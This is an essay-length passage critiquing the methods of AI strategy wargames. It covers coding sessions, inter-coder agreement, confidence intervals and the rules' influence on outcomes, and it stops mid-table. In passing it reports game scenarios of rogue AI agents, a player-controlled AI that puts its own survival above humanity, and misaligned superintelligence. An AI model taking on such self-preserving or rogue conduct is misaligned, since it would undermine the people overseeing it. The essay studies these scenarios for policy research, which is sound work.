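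Such a claim can be true and useful without a count of sessions, because it describes disagreements among people who faced the same crisis. If officials' views on first-mover advantage largely determine their advice, that would matter for policy. But people often adjust their factual beliefs to fit the policy they already prefer, and a discussion can't show whether the belief or the preference came first. RAND could test the claim by telling some groups that the advantage would last and others that rivals would catch up within months.

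The Viral Uplift players faced similar choices about weapons. Besides the pandemic, several states and other groups were racing to acquire biological weapons designed with AI. The 119 participants debated whether AI had transformed the biological threat or only increased it. They also disagreed over whether governments should restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. Their highest-priority capability was better biological surveillance and early warning, which is a common recommendation for pandemics of any origin.

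### Jobs, companies and public trust

RAND's report on economic and societal impacts is the closest it has come to a large series of games on a narrow subject. It covers 26 sessions of two scenarios, so at least one scenario must have had 13 or more. Players "across nearly every game" warned that AGI could replace whole categories of workers faster than retraining schemes or unemployment benefits could respond. RAND also reports concerns that a country dependent on income tax would lose revenue just as more people needed support. Players repeatedly worried that a few AI companies could become powerful enough to resist oversight and capture the political process.

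They didn't find a good answer to competition with China. Adopting AI quickly might worsen unrest at home, while adopting it slowly might mean falling behind economically and politically. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising reported a similar dilemma for companies that put resources into safety, though in that game the rules impose the disadvantage.

"Nearly every game" describes what players said when RAND presented them with an economic and social crisis caused by AI. It shows that former officials, business leaders and researchers find mass job displacement a plausible consequence of AGI, or at least one worth discussing. No group saw a job market collapse as a result of its own decisions. RAND recommends real-time monitoring of the labour market, emergency spending powers and trials of shorter working weeks and universal basic income. The sessions support the idea that governments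 should consider these measures, but they don't test any of them.

RAND's wording sometimes hides this limit. RAND writes in its summary of Societal Warfare that players "found" that hostile propaganda succeeded because its targets already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because it was convincing. But the game had no public to persuade. RAND wrote the Chinese campaign in advance, and the players, a mix of former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers, offered an explanation for it. They may well be right, but evidence for their explanation would have to come from studies of real propaganda.

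Two Robot Insurgency groups discussed what ordinary people should do, and neither reached a consensus. Some participants thought a threat on that scale called for something like civil defence, with citizens perhaps destroying dangerous machines themselves. Others replied that vigilantes might wreck systems the country needed for its recovery. Both groups agreed that the government would need a clear message.

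Some of RAND's findings describe behaviour. Societal Warfare players struggled to decide in time who was responsible and what to do about it. The European officials debated whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis when they could have been responding, so they asked for thresholds agreed in advance. An observer can see this delay whether or not anyone later agrees that thresholds would help. The delay does depend on the format, because people who have just met and have two hours to learn a fictional crisis will probably be slower than a real committee with staff and briefing papers.

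### What more runs would add

Smith and colleagues hope that trends over "a sufficiently large number of runs" will eventually let them judge which policies are best, but they don't say how many runs that would take.

More runs would give a better estimate of how often groups raise an issue or recommend an action, but they would not show that the action works. Even if fifty groups all recommended shutting down infected robots, RAND would not know whether a shutdown would stop the AI agents, because the second turn would present the same events whatever they recommended. To choose between policies, RAND would need other evidence of what the policies achieve, such as technical tests of how quickly companies can disable their machines.

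Smith and colleagues also plan to change the scenario. In some future sessions, players may be able to identify the attacker quickly or begin with better-protected infrastructure. Other groups may receive a finished plan to criticise. Comparing these sessions with the original four could show whether a capability changes the advice players give. If groups that can identify the attacker still argue for an hour and reach the same recommendations, investing in attribution would look less urgent than the first four groups thought. For testing this, a dozen sessions under each condition might be more useful than a hundred sessions of the same scenario.

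### Tsunami and Breakwater

RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a game about what happens to relations between states as they develop and adopt AGI. Players act as national leaders who have to absorb the technology while dealing with economic, military and cultural problems. The paper presents lessons about how nations might behave and how to design such games.

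RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a narrower game for studying preventive action, meaning an attack on a competitor's AI industry to slow its progress. The researchers want to know when a state in the race would resort to cyberattacks or military force, how its beliefs about the speed of AI development affect the risks it will take, and what makes the competition more or less stable.

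RAND's summaries of the two papers don't state how many times anyone has played either game. The Breakwater paper refers to "early plays" and calls its results "initial observations and hypotheses". In an invented example, an observation would be that the Chinese team attacked American data centres in one session after learning that the United States was close to AGI. A hypothesis would be that states attack when they believe a rival is about to reach AGI. An accurate record is enough to support the observation, but testing the hypothesis requires sessions in which the rival seems close to AGI and sessions in which it doesn't.

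Breakwater is about preventive attacks, which were also the finding that most alarmed the facilitators of Intelligence Rising. If Breakwater's players also attack the leader, that would be better evidence than another ten sessions of Intelligence Rising, since different people designed the rules. The evidence would still not be fully independent, because players are likely to notice what the game is about and consider a preventive attack earlier than they otherwise would.

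### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project reports more than 30 sessions of its exercise, which takes four hours and works for eight to fourteen people. The game begins in April 2027 of the *AI 2027* scenario. An American company has just built an AI that writes software better than any human. China has stolen the model's weights and is running its own copy, and research on both sides is speeding up. The designers start there because they consider it the last moment in the scenario anywhere close to a robust prediction. They expect governments to do little before that point and to consider extreme measures after it.

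In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler describes a session he played in with about a dozen people and a facilitator from the *AI 2027* team. Adler played the AI. Others played the US president and the president's chief of staff, and one man represented everyone working on AI safety. Each round took 30 minutes and covered a few months, so a four-hour session has room for at most eight rounds, or perhaps two years of game time. AI capabilities advanced at the pace that *AI 2027* forecasts.

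Before play began, Adler rolled dice to determine the values of the AI he was playing. The AI wasn't evil, but it would put its own survival ahead of the good of humanity if it had to choose. It was soon supposed to become far cleverer than Adler, and he thought his plans were probably worse than anything a real superintelligence would devise.

The AI Futures Project summarises the endings in a few sentences and gives no counts. Most sessions end with the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Governments are sometimes "asleep at the wheel" and let power pass to the leading company. The AI sometimes follows human intentions and is sometimes misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers didn't want. Cyberattacks always occur. China sometimes invades Taiwan, and in a few cases the conflict grows into a world war.

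Adler's account helps explain these outcomes. If AI always advances at the forecast pace, we would expect most sessions to reach superintelligence. The exceptions would be more interesting, but the project doesn't say whether players in those sessions agreed to stop, fought a war first or ran out of time. If dice choose the AI's values in every session, how often it starts out misaligned depends mainly on the odds the designers set. The player's choices matter after that, because an AI that would put itself first in an emergency may never face one. The cyberattacks are also less surprising because the starting position includes the theft of an AI model and gives both sides software that is excellent at finding weaknesses in computer systems.

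That leaves the passive governments, the invasions of Taiwan and the wars as the outcomes that players had most influence over. Numbers would also be most useful for these outcomes. A world war in "a few cases" might mean three sessions, or about one in ten. That is a high rate for a catastrophe, but three sessions is a small number to estimate it from.

Adler's session can't fill this gap, because a single account can show how the rules work and what it is like to play a misaligned AI, but not how often anything happens. People are also presumably more likely to write about a memorable session than a dull one.

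The number of sessions behind *AI 2027* is also uncertain. The project's website lists "more than a dozen" exercises with hundreds of different people, while the teaching walkthrough gives the number as roughly 25. Both may be right. If sessions were limited to fourteen players then, as they are now, reaching even two hundred different people would have taken at least fifteen sessions.

The exercise and the scenario aren't independent sources of evidence. Earlier sessions informed *AI 2027*, and later sessions now take their starting position and speed of AI progress from it. When new players reach an ending that resembles the published scenario, this may be partly because earlier players influenced the scenario.

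## How is a session turned into data?

Someone has to decide what happened in each session, and whether it counts, before anyone can claim that something happened "in most games". Social scientists call this coding, and they do it by comparing a record of the session with a written definition and marking the event as present or absent. The organisers of AI strategy games have mostly condensed notes and memories into a list of themes instead, and readers see only the list.

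### How the facilitators of Intelligence Rising compiled their list

The forms that facilitators filled in after some sessions of Intelligence Rising are the closest thing to session-by-session data. The instruction to "rank the presence" of eleven themes is ambiguous, so a facilitator may have scored each theme separately or put them in order. If they put them in order, espionage could drop from second place to fifth because the session also had a war, even if there was as much spying as usual.

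The 17 completed forms would hold 187 ratings if the facilitators rated every theme. Gruetzemacher and colleagues used the forms to refresh the facilitators' memories, and published neither the form nor the ratings. Alexander Saeri, the only one of the four authors who wasn't a facilitator, compiled a document for each facilitator from that person's own forms. Each facilitator then wrote a list alone. At a meeting led by Saeri, the three sorted their answers into labelled groups on an online whiteboard. This grouping produced the article's twelve recurring patterns.

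The facilitators sensibly wrote their lists alone, which stopped the most talkative one from setting the agenda. But the table doesn't show whether a pattern was on all three lists or only one before the meeting. Three facilitators separately writing that the runner-up attacks the leader would be better evidence than one writing it and the others agreeing when they saw it.

Most sessions have no form, and the 26 without one could change any count substantially. Facilitators may have been more likely to fill in a form after an eventful session, or less likely because they were tired. For the sessions without forms, the authors relied mostly on memories going back almost four years. People remember a nuclear strike better than two companies sharing safety research, so dramatic events probably seem more common than they were.

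The three sets of memories also overlap. The facilitators ran 20, 19 and 15 sessions, a total of 54, so between six and eleven of the 43 sessions must have had more than one facilitator. The same story from a memorable session could therefore appear on two lists. The facilitators also regularly shared lessons from their sessions, which the authors acknowledge makes the reflections less independent. If one facilitator had decided that the companies' talk about safety was hypocritical, the others probably knew this before they started writing.

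### How RAND summarises its notes

For the 26 sessions on economic and societal impacts, RAND's notetakers used a standard template. Researchers then used a secure internal AI tool to synthesise the findings, and people reviewed the result for accuracy and completeness. RAND also used a standard template for the Societal Warfare sessions, but it doesn't mention an AI tool in its summary of the method. For Robot Insurgency, Smith and colleagues report that analysts who had watched the sessions later reviewed the notes to identify the issues that the players' decisions had depended on.

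A template makes sessions easier to compare because every notetaker looks for the same kinds of thing, but people can still disagree about which heading a remark belongs under. In the Robot Insurgency sessions, players said it would be important to understand the AI system once they knew it had gone rogue. Smith's team took this to imply that the government needs a capability for assessing AI models rapidly. That is a reasonable inference, but another analyst might have filed the remark under key issues, as a question the players couldn't answer. The count of groups that wanted a new capability would then be lower.

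Human reviewers of the AI tool's synthesis are probably better at catching false claims than omissions. They can check a claim by looking it up in the notes, but to find what the tool left out, they would have to read the notes on all 26 sessions, which cover about 52 hours of discussion. That would take much of the work the tool was supposed to save. RAND's summary doesn't explain how the reviewers checked the synthesis.

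Readers can't repeat the check either. RAND reports that players warned about job losses "across nearly every game", which could mean 25 sessions or 22. That count could also include sessions in which one player mentioned the risk in passing. A table with a row for each of the 26 sessions and a definition of what counted as a warning would clear this up. RAND could publish both without the notes, which presumably contain candid remarks by former officials.

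### Coding a session step by step

Researchers who study archives and interviews have a stricter procedure that would also work for games. The first step is to choose the unit, the thing the researcher counts. For an outcome such as a world war, the obvious unit is the session. For espionage, it might be the turn or the individual attempt, because counting by session would treat a session with one theft the same as a session with nine. *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (2023), a study of the records of foreign-policy meetings, has an appendix section on how the researchers divided the records into segments, along with sections on how they collected the records and what types of decision they distinguished.

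The researcher then writes a codebook, a set of definitions that coders use to record an event as present or absent. An entry for a broken agreement might read: "Record a broken agreement if two or more teams accept stated terms and one team later does something the terms forbid, whether or not the others find out. Ignore offers that nobody accepted."

Some cases are still hard to code, such as when a team secretly tries to defect from a treaty and fails. The codebook needs a rule for whether this counts as breaking the agreement, because coders will otherwise decide differently.

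It makes sense to try out the draft coding definitions on a few sessions and revise them. But the researcher should finish revising before reading the rest, and then code the trial sessions again from scratch. Otherwise the definitions tend to drift towards whatever the sessions contain.

The coders shouldn't know what the researcher expects to find. Someone who has heard that AI treaties usually fail is more likely to read an ambiguous move as a betrayal. Hiding the end of the session can also help, since a coder who knows it ended in war may see every earlier quarrel as the start of one. Facilitators already know how their own sessions ended, so someone else has to code them, using a log of moves or at least a detailed narrative. The narratives on Intelligence Rising's 17 forms might be good enough for a first attempt.

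### What counts as an alliance between a company and its government?

Even a finding that sounds simple, such as AI companies allying with their governments, needs clear definitions. In Intelligence Rising, these relationships ranged from informal cooperation to partnership and nationalisation. Gruetzemacher and colleagues count partnerships as nationalisation in a footnote to their preprint but separate the two in their table. Either choice is defensible, but they give different totals for nationalisation.

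For each session in an invented series of 40, a coder notes the closest relationship that the US government and the US company reached. They stayed apart in 6 sessions, cooperated informally in 14, and formed a partnership in 15. In the other 5, the government nationalised the company.

| What the codebook counts as an alliance | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any cooperation, including informal | 34 | 85% |
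| Partnership or nationalisation | 20 | 50% |
| Partnership only | 15 | 38% |
| Nationalisation only | 5 | 13% |
| Any cooperation, in either the US or China | 40 | 100% |

The same sessions would support an article on how companies almost always ally with their governments and another on how rarely governments take control of them. One reason not to count nationalisation as an alliance is that a company fighting a takeover in court is hardly an ally. The last row reaches 100 per cent if the two Chinese teams play as one bloc in every session, as they effectively did in Intelligence Rising. The numbers also depend on when partnerships are counted. One that collapsed in the fourth turn counts here, but it wouldn't count in a study of how sessions ended.

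The right row depends on the research question. Studying whether companies can stay independent of the state requires a different definition from studying whether the law on nationalisation matters. But a researcher who picks the definition after seeing the counts can pick the row that suits their argument. Choosing the definition beforehand or publishing every row prevents this.

### How far do two coders agree?

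Suppose the codebook had included the item "the US government and the US company formed an alliance" without defining "alliance". Two people code the 40 sessions separately. Both say yes in 22 sessions and both say no in 8. They disagree on the other 10, with each coder saying yes to 5 of them.

The two coders agree on 30 of the 40 sessions, or 75 per cent, but they would have agreed on many sessions by chance. Each coder said yes 27 times. If both had scattered their 27 yeses at random, they would both have said yes in about 18 sessions (27 × 27 ÷ 40) and both said no in about 4 (13 × 13 ÷ 40), for an agreement of about 56 per cent.

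Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, measures inter-coder agreement after allowing for chance. It divides the agreement the coders achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved:

κ = (0.75 − 0.56) ÷ (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.43

A kappa of 0 means the coders agreed no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they agreed on everything. A kappa of 0.43 is moderate by a common rule of thumb, but many researchers would want a much higher figure before drawing conclusions from the codes.

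The matching totals hide the coders' disagreement. Each coder would report an alliance in 27 of 40 sessions, or 68 per cent, but both found one in only 22 sessions, and at least one did in 32. Depending on how the researcher settles the 10 disputed sessions, the in-game frequency of alliances could be anywhere from 55 to 80 per cent.

The disagreements also show where the codebook needs fixing. If these are the 40 sessions in the table, the coders could easily have agreed on all 20 partnerships and nationalisations and on the 6 sessions without cooperation. All ten disagreements would then be among the 14 sessions of informal cooperation. The codebook needs a rule for those, perhaps that the two teams must have exchanged resources or planned a move together. Two people, preferably ones who took no part in the argument over the old rule, can then code the sessions again with the new one.

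Coders usually settle their remaining differences by discussion. The researcher should report the kappa from before that discussion, because a kappa calculated afterwards will be high even if the coders disagreed a lot at first. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising reached a shared list through discussion, so nobody can calculate how closely they had agreed about any particular session.

Kappa works badly for events that nearly always happen, and strategy games seem to produce a lot of those. If, out of 40 sessions, two coders both recorded a race in 33, neither did in 1, and each recorded a race that the other did not in 3, they would agree on 85 per cent of sessions. Their kappa would be only 0.17, because two people who say yes almost every time will mostly agree by chance. For an event that neither coder records, such as a team delaying RTAI over safety concerns, the formula divides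 zero by zero. Researchers should therefore publish the four counts as well as the kappa.

Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either. If the facilitator forgot to write down a theft, two careful coders will agree that it didn't happen.

### Coding old wargames

Researchers can code games long after they were played. Political scientist Reid Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, used the records of Cold War exercises to study why senior US officials in them decided against nuclear attacks. As Ludvik (2019) describes in *Article Review 120*, Pauly searched the records of 26 political-military wargames held between 1958 and 1972 for five kinds of reason and counted the wargames in which each occurred. The records included discussions after play in which participants explained their decisions.

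Deterrence, meaning fear of retaliation, came up in twelve wargames. Practicality, the argument that the military aim could be achieved without nuclear weapons, came up in nine, and concern for reputation in eight. Ethical reasons appeared in only three records, although Ludvik says two elsewhere in the review, and the danger of setting a precedent in only one. A wargame could count under several headings.

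Pauly put his coding and excerpts from the records in an online appendix. Ludvik used these to check the coding decisions and found about a quarter of them debatable. In the wargame EPSILON 72, for example, participants saw no real role for nuclear weapons in the limited fighting they faced, and also worried that using them would lead to escalation. Pauly coded the passage as deterrence. Ludvik thinks that deterrence and practicality together might have been more appropriate. In another wargame, DETEX, the players couldn't see how nuclear bombing would deter further attacks. Pauly coded this as ambiguous, but Ludvik considers practicality a plausible reading.

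If both disputed wargames were counted under practicality, and Pauly hadn't already counted them there because of another passage, its total would rise from nine to eleven. That would put it almost level with deterrence, so the order of the leading explanations is uncertain. Ethical reasons would remain rare unless Pauly had misread many records. Publishing a codebook and the coded passages is useful mainly because critics can check which conclusions depend on a disputed decision. Nobody outside the projects can do this for Intelligence Rising or RAND's sessions.

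Ludvik also complains that the appendix describes most of the scenarios in only a few words. It describes the first, POLEX I, only as the "Poland crisis". If the Soviet Union was merely suppressing a revolt in its own bloc, as it did in Hungary in 1956, it is not surprising that the American players didn't use nuclear weapons. If NATO was already fighting the Warsaw Pact, their restraint is much more interesting. A data set of AI strategy games would need this kind of background too, including the rules, the starting position and the events the facilitator introduced.

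### Language models as coders

Two people coding 40 transcripts of four-hour sessions would each have to read 160 hours of conversation, so this is an obvious job for a language model. RAND's AI tool synthesized sessions into themes, and a reader can't easily tell what such a synthesis left out. A model used for coding marks whether each event in the codebook happened in each session, and can quote the passage it relied on. A person can check that passage in a minute, but finding an event the model missed still takes a full reading of the transcript.

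Before relying on the model, a researcher would need to compare its coding with people's. Two people and the model could code the same fifteen sessions. If the two people reach a kappa of 0.8 with each other and the model reaches only 0.5 with either of them, the model isn't ready. If the people reach only 0.43 and the model does about as well with each of them, the model is roughly as consistent as a third person, and the definitions need work before anyone codes the rest. RAND doesn't report in its summary how closely its tool's synthesis matched what people found in the same notes.

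Running the same model twice doesn't provide a second coder, because both runs are likely to make the same mistakes. Running it with several definitions is more useful. A model could quickly recode every session under each definition in the alliance table, so researchers would have little excuse for publishing results from only one.

Models are also hard to keep blind. A research assistant may never have heard of AI strategy games, but a model's training data may well include *AI 2027* and the published findings from Intelligence Rising. Where a log is vague, the model might fill the gap with the familiar story of companies racing and treaties collapsing. Researchers can test for this by writing fake logs in which the treaty holds or the company keeps its distance from the government, mixing them with real ones, and counting how often the model records a betrayal or an alliance that isn't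 there.

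## How much can a few dozen sessions establish?

Even if the coders got every session right, a finding that China invaded Taiwan in, say, 5 of 15 sessions would describe only those 15 groups. Another 15 groups playing the same game might have produced two invasions, or eight. Researchers usually want to know the true rate, meaning the share of sessions in which the event would occur if similar people could play the same game any number of times. That rate is still a fact about the game, and a few dozen sessions can only estimate it.

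### The range around a count

The facilitators' "around a third of the most recent games" could mean five in 15. Researchers usually express the uncertainty as a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 samples.

The statistician Edwin Wilson's method is a good one for small samples. It finds the true rates that could easily have produced the observed share. If the true rate is *r*, the share seen in *n* independent sessions typically misses it by about √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*), the standard error. Wilson's method keeps every *r* that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share.

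Taiwan was invaded in 5 of 15 sessions of Intelligence Rising, or 33 per cent. If the true rate were 10 per cent, the standard error would be about 8 percentage points. The observed share would then be three standard errors away, which is too far, so the method rejects 10 per cent. If the true rate were 50 per cent, the standard error would be about 13 points and the observed share only 1.3 standard errors away, so the method keeps 50 per cent. It keeps all rates from 15 to 58 per cent. Invasions might therefore be fairly unusual in the game, or they might happen in more than half of all sessions.

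It takes about four times as many sessions to cut the range in half. For an outcome that occurs in a third of 60 sessions, the range is 23 to 46 per cent. The range is much wider for smaller groups of sessions. If four of five agreements to slow down RTAI ended in defection, the true rate of defection could be anywhere from 38 to 96 per cent. If the "few cases" of world war in the AI Futures Project's exercise were 3 sessions out of 30, the range would be 3 to 26 per cent.

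### When something never happens

The claim that no team delayed deploying RTAI over safety needs a slightly different calculation. If teams would wait in 5 per cent of sessions, the chance of seeing nobody wait in 43 independent sessions would be 0.95 multiplied by itself 43 times, or about 11 per cent. That would be a bit of a coincidence but nothing remarkable. If teams would wait in 10 per cent of sessions, the chance would be only about 1 per cent. The conventional cut-off is the rate at which the chance falls to 5 per cent:

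(1 − *r*)⁴³ = 0.05, which gives *r* ≈ 6.7%

Dividing 3 by the number of sessions gives nearly the same answer, 7 per cent, without a calculator. So 43 refusals in a row are compatible with a game where some team would wait about once in 15 sessions.

There were also slightly fewer than 43 opportunities to wait. The facilitators gave the deploying team the choice in "almost all" sessions, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that a session occasionally ended before anyone reached RTAI because one side already had a decisive advantage in cyber power. With 38 opportunities, for example, the upper limit would be 7.6 per cent.

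The same reasoning applies to events that occur in every session. All four groups in RAND's Robot Insurgency sessions wanted a private channel to Beijing, but four out of four is compatible with a true rate as low as 47 per cent. Cyberattacks occurred in every session of the AI Futures Project's exercise. If there were 30 sessions, the true rate is probably at least 90 per cent.

### Sessions run by the same people

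These calculations assume that the sessions are independent, so that knowing how one went doesn't help to predict another. Sessions run by the same facilitator aren't independent, because the facilitator brings the same habits of judgement to each. If one facilitator's sessions often end in war, we learn less about the game from a 15th session with that facilitator than from a first session with somebody new.

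Statisticians measure this resemblance with the intraclass correlation, ρ (rho). A ρ of 0 means two sessions with the same facilitator are no more alike than any other two, and a ρ of 1 means they always turn out the same. For an event that occurs in half of all sessions, a ρ of 0.1 means each facilitator's own rate typically differs from the average by about 16 percentage points. One facilitator might see the event in 34 per cent of sessions, another in 50 per cent and the third in 66 per cent.

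To see what this does to a count, take a facilitator who runs *m* sessions, and score each session 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. If the sessions were independent, the variance of the facilitator's total (a measure of how much it would vary by luck) would be *m* times the variance of a single session. When the sessions resemble each other, each of them also tends to move with the *m* − 1 others, which adds ρ for each. The variance therefore grows by a factor called the design effect:

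design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

The effective sample size is the number of sessions divided by the design effect. It is the number of independent sessions that would give as much information as the related ones played. If three facilitators had each run a third of the 43 sessions, *m* would be 14.3. With ρ at 0.1, the design effect would be 2.33 and the effective sample size 43 ÷ 2.33, or about 18. If no session had a delay, the upper limit on the true rate would rise from 6.7 per cent for 43 independent sessions to about 15 per cent for 18. This is an approximation, because the design effect formula describes how much an average varies and the limit concerns a run of zeros.

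The value of 0.1 is an assumption. Nobody has published the session-by-session data needed to calculate ρ for Intelligence Rising, and three facilitators would be too few for a good estimate anyway. Even complete data on the no-delay claim couldn't be used to estimate ρ, because every session had the same result, so there is no variation to compare. The best option is to test how the answer changes with different values of ρ.

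| Assumed ρ | 43 sessions are worth about | Highest true rate compatible with no delays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43 | 7% |
| 0.05 | 26 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 18 | 15% |
| 0.2 | 12 | 23% |
| 1 | 3 | 63% |

Assuming three equal groups is also a simplification. In an appendix to their preprint, Gruetzemacher and colleagues list who ran each session. Avin ran 12 alone, Gruetzemacher 11 and Fox 10, and at least two of them ran each of the other 10 together. Treating the shared sessions as a fourth group gives an effective sample size of about 22. That is too high, because a session that Avin ran with Fox probably resembles the ones each of them ran alone. The three facilitators also shared lessons with each other, so even sessions with different facilitators were not fully independent. Sessions with similar players, such as the seven for university courses, could also resemble each other.

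If the same people keep running the game, extra sessions soon add little information. With ρ at 0.1, 300 sessions run by three facilitators would be equivalent to about 28 independent ones, and no number of sessions run by those three could be equivalent to more than 30. Ten facilitators splitting 43 sessions equally would produce the equivalent of 32. A group would therefore learn more about its game by training new facilitators than by running more sessions with the existing ones.

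### Sessions without records

Even perfect coding can't recover what happened in sessions with no completed form. Suppose that the 17 completed forms from Intelligence Rising recorded espionage in 15 sessions. The total could then be anywhere from 15 of 43 sessions (35 per cent), if none of the other 26 had any espionage, to 41 of 43 (95 per cent), if all of them did. The records alone can't narrow this range, and it would be just as wide for any other event because its width depends only on the number of missing forms.

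This differs from a confidence interval, which allows for chance variation in a sample, because the uncertainty here is about sessions that have already taken place. The 17 forms aren't a random sample, since the facilitators chose when to fill one in. If they were, 15 of 17 would put the true rate between 66 and 97 per cent.

Better information about individual sessions narrows the range. If the facilitators knew that espionage took place in ten particular sessions without forms, the lower limit would rise from 35 to 58 per cent. Each further session that somebody can reconstruct narrows the range by a little more than 2 points.

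The no-delay claim relies on memory in the same way. Even if all 17 forms recorded a team going ahead, delays could still have occurred in as many as 60 per cent of sessions, and only the facilitators' recollections rule that out. A single forgotten delay would weaken the claim only slightly, raising the upper limit on the delay rate for 43 independent sessions from about 7 per cent to 11 per cent.

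### Linked events and chance patterns

Events within a session also depend on one another. In Intelligence Rising, a theft on the last turn can provoke an attack, and the attack can end a treaty. If all three happened in the same ten sessions, a table would show three patterns with ten sessions each, although the theft might have caused the other two. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report twelve clusters that overlap in this way. For example, the runner-up's late attack on the leader appears both under the effects of races and under Taiwan.

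Counting units smaller than a session can hide this dependence. Several teams often deploy RTAI on the same final turn, so a researcher might count each team's refusal to wait separately. If two teams deployed in each session, there would be 86 refusals, and the upper limit would appear to fall to 3.4 per cent. But two teams in the same session face the same deadline, and each knows that the other may deploy, so the second refusal adds little information.

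Looking for whatever recurs creates another problem. Suppose a researcher lists 100 unrelated events, each with a true rate of 20 per cent. In 43 independent sessions, each event has a 1.6 per cent chance of occurring in at least 15 of them, which would look like "around a third". There is about an 81 per cent chance that at least one of the 100 events does so. A report that mentioned only that event would make it seem more typical of the game than the other 99.

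Links between events are even easier to find by accident. Twelve patterns can form 66 pairs. If none of the patterns were related, and the researcher accepted any link that luck would produce only 5 per cent of the time, about three pairs would appear linked. Sorting the sessions by type of client as well would produce more accidental links. A claim such as "sessions with a pause end better" could easily come from a search like this.

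Chance is an implausible explanation for patterns that appeared in nearly every session. An event with a true rate of 20 per cent would practically never occur in 40 of 43 sessions. For patterns that appeared at intermediate rates, a researcher could form hypotheses from the early sessions and test them on the later ones. Intelligence Rising had 28 sessions before 2023 and 15 afterwards, which is enough for a rough check. The check would need to use coded sessions, because the facilitators' general impressions already draw on both periods.

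### When the game changes during the series

The rate of an outcome has a clear meaning only if the game stays the same. In an invented example, China invades Taiwan in 4 of the first 28 sessions. The designers then make chips more valuable, and it invades in 8 of the next 15. The invasion rate was 14 per cent before the change and 53 per cent after it, so the overall figure of 12 in 43, or 28 per cent, is wrong for both versions. More sessions would make the average more precise, but it would still describe neither version.

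Gruetzemacher and colleagues left out the sessions that used a "policy tree", a set of rules for AI governance that they introduced in 2023 and the largest change in their series. They also made smaller changes to the rules and materials, but report no significant change to the core of the game. However, at a participant's request, they added a mechanism for computing power because chips had become so important in play. They don't say when they added it or how many of the 43 sessions used it. They report the invasions of Taiwan only for the most recent sessions, so if those sessions used the new mechanism, the "third" may describe a slightly different game from the one played earlier.

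Designers who want to count outcomes can still improve their game during a series if they keep a dated list of changes and report each version separately. This leaves fewer sessions per version, which is a serious drawback for a series of 43.

### Possible, common or rare

One session is enough to show that something can happen in a game. Teams used nuclear weapons in a few sessions of Intelligence Rising, which shows that the rules allow it and that some players will do it. That may be enough for someone designing a training exercise or looking for dangers nobody has planned for. But an outcome's absence doesn't show that it can't happen. An outcome with a true rate of 2 per cent has about a 42 per cent chance of never appearing in 43 independent sessions.

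A few dozen sessions can also separate common events from rare ones, even after a large allowance for dependence. If 43 sessions provide only as much information as 18 independent ones, an event that occurred in 39 of them has a true rate of roughly 70 to 98 per cent, and one that occurred in 4 has a rate of roughly 2 to 30 per cent. Events that occurred in 25 and 18 sessions would have ranges of 36 to 77 and 23 to 64 per cent, which overlap too much to show with confidence which event is more typical of the game. Delaying RTAI over safety is clearly rare. Even at the upper limit of 15 per cent, few teams would do it in the game as these three facilitators ran it.

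## How much of the pattern comes from the rules and the facilitators?

If the designers of Intelligence Rising changed the odds in its US elections, the share of sessions with a disrupted American strategy would change, even if every player behaved as before. To interpret a pattern, we need to know how much of it the players produced.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues make this question easier to answer than most papers do by pairing the recurring patterns they report with rules or components of the game. Some of these pairings explain very little. For the finding that the Chinese government and its technology company act as one, the table lists only that both are playable teams. Other patterns are paired with a rule that accounts for much of the result, most clearly those on elections, broken agreements and endings in which several teams deploy RTAI.

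### Elections

The facilitator rolls dice to decide US elections, taking account of circumstances in the game such as unrest over unemployment, the economy or foreign interference. If a session began with a Democratic president and each party had an even chance in every election, a Republican would win at least one of two elections in 75 per cent of sessions, and at least one of three in 88 per cent. Most sessions would therefore include the change of party that the facilitators found disruptive, whatever the players did.

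The rules also help explain why US teams seemed preoccupied with elections. A team has two policy actions per turn, or twelve in a six-turn session. A team that uses both actions to campaign before each of three elections devotes half its actions to domestic politics. A real administration has departments that can draft AI regulation while the president campaigns, so the limit on actions probably exaggerates the distraction.

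The table lists no rule behind the finding that China acted consistently, but China has no equivalent of the US election that the table does list. A US player may have to change parties halfway through a session, whereas a Chinese player keeps the same role throughout. This difference may explain some of the steadiness that impressed the facilitators. If the designers added a dice roll for a leadership crisis in Beijing, the Chinese team would probably look less steady.

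The dice put a Republican in office, but the players themselves decided to abandon the previous president's agreements. To separate the two, one could take only the sessions in which the presidency changed parties and count how often the US team broke with its earlier policy. Changes from a Republican to a Democrat, which the dice also produce, should be counted the same way.

### Broken agreements

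The facilitator's secret question about defection is an optional rule. The finding that at least one team usually defects may reflect how many teams the facilitator asks as well as how trustworthy the players are. In the example that Gruetzemacher and colleagues give, the United States and China lead the treaty and the companies support it, so four teams may have to answer.

Suppose each team has an 80 per cent chance of complying, independently of the others. All four would comply in 41 per cent of sessions (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The facilitator would see at least one defection in the other 59 per cent and could fairly write that treaties usually fail, although 80 per cent of teams complied. If the facilitator asked only the two governments, they would see at least one defection in 36 per cent of sessions.

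Because the question may give players the idea of cheating, facilitators should record prompted and unprompted defections separately, which would take almost no effort. Unprompted defections, such as the Microsoft team's secret research, would be much better evidence of what players are inclined to do.

Testing the rule itself is harder because so few sessions produce a treaty on RTAI. Some sessions could begin with the treaty already signed. The facilitator would ask the secret question in a randomly chosen half of them, while teams in the other half could still cheat on their own initiative. If defections were nearly as common without the question, it would be hard to attribute them to the rule.

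### Endings with several RTAI systems

Extra teams make a bad ending more likely because each system gets its own safety roll and one failure is enough. The designers could instead have used a single roll for every system, since teams that relied on the same published safety research might build systems that are all safe or all unsafe. They could also have required only one success, since a safe system might be able to contain the unsafe ones. The table shows the share of good endings under each rule if a roll succeeds 70 per cent of the time.

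| Teams that deploy RTAI | One unsafe system ruins the ending (the actual rule) | All systems share one roll | One safe system protects everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
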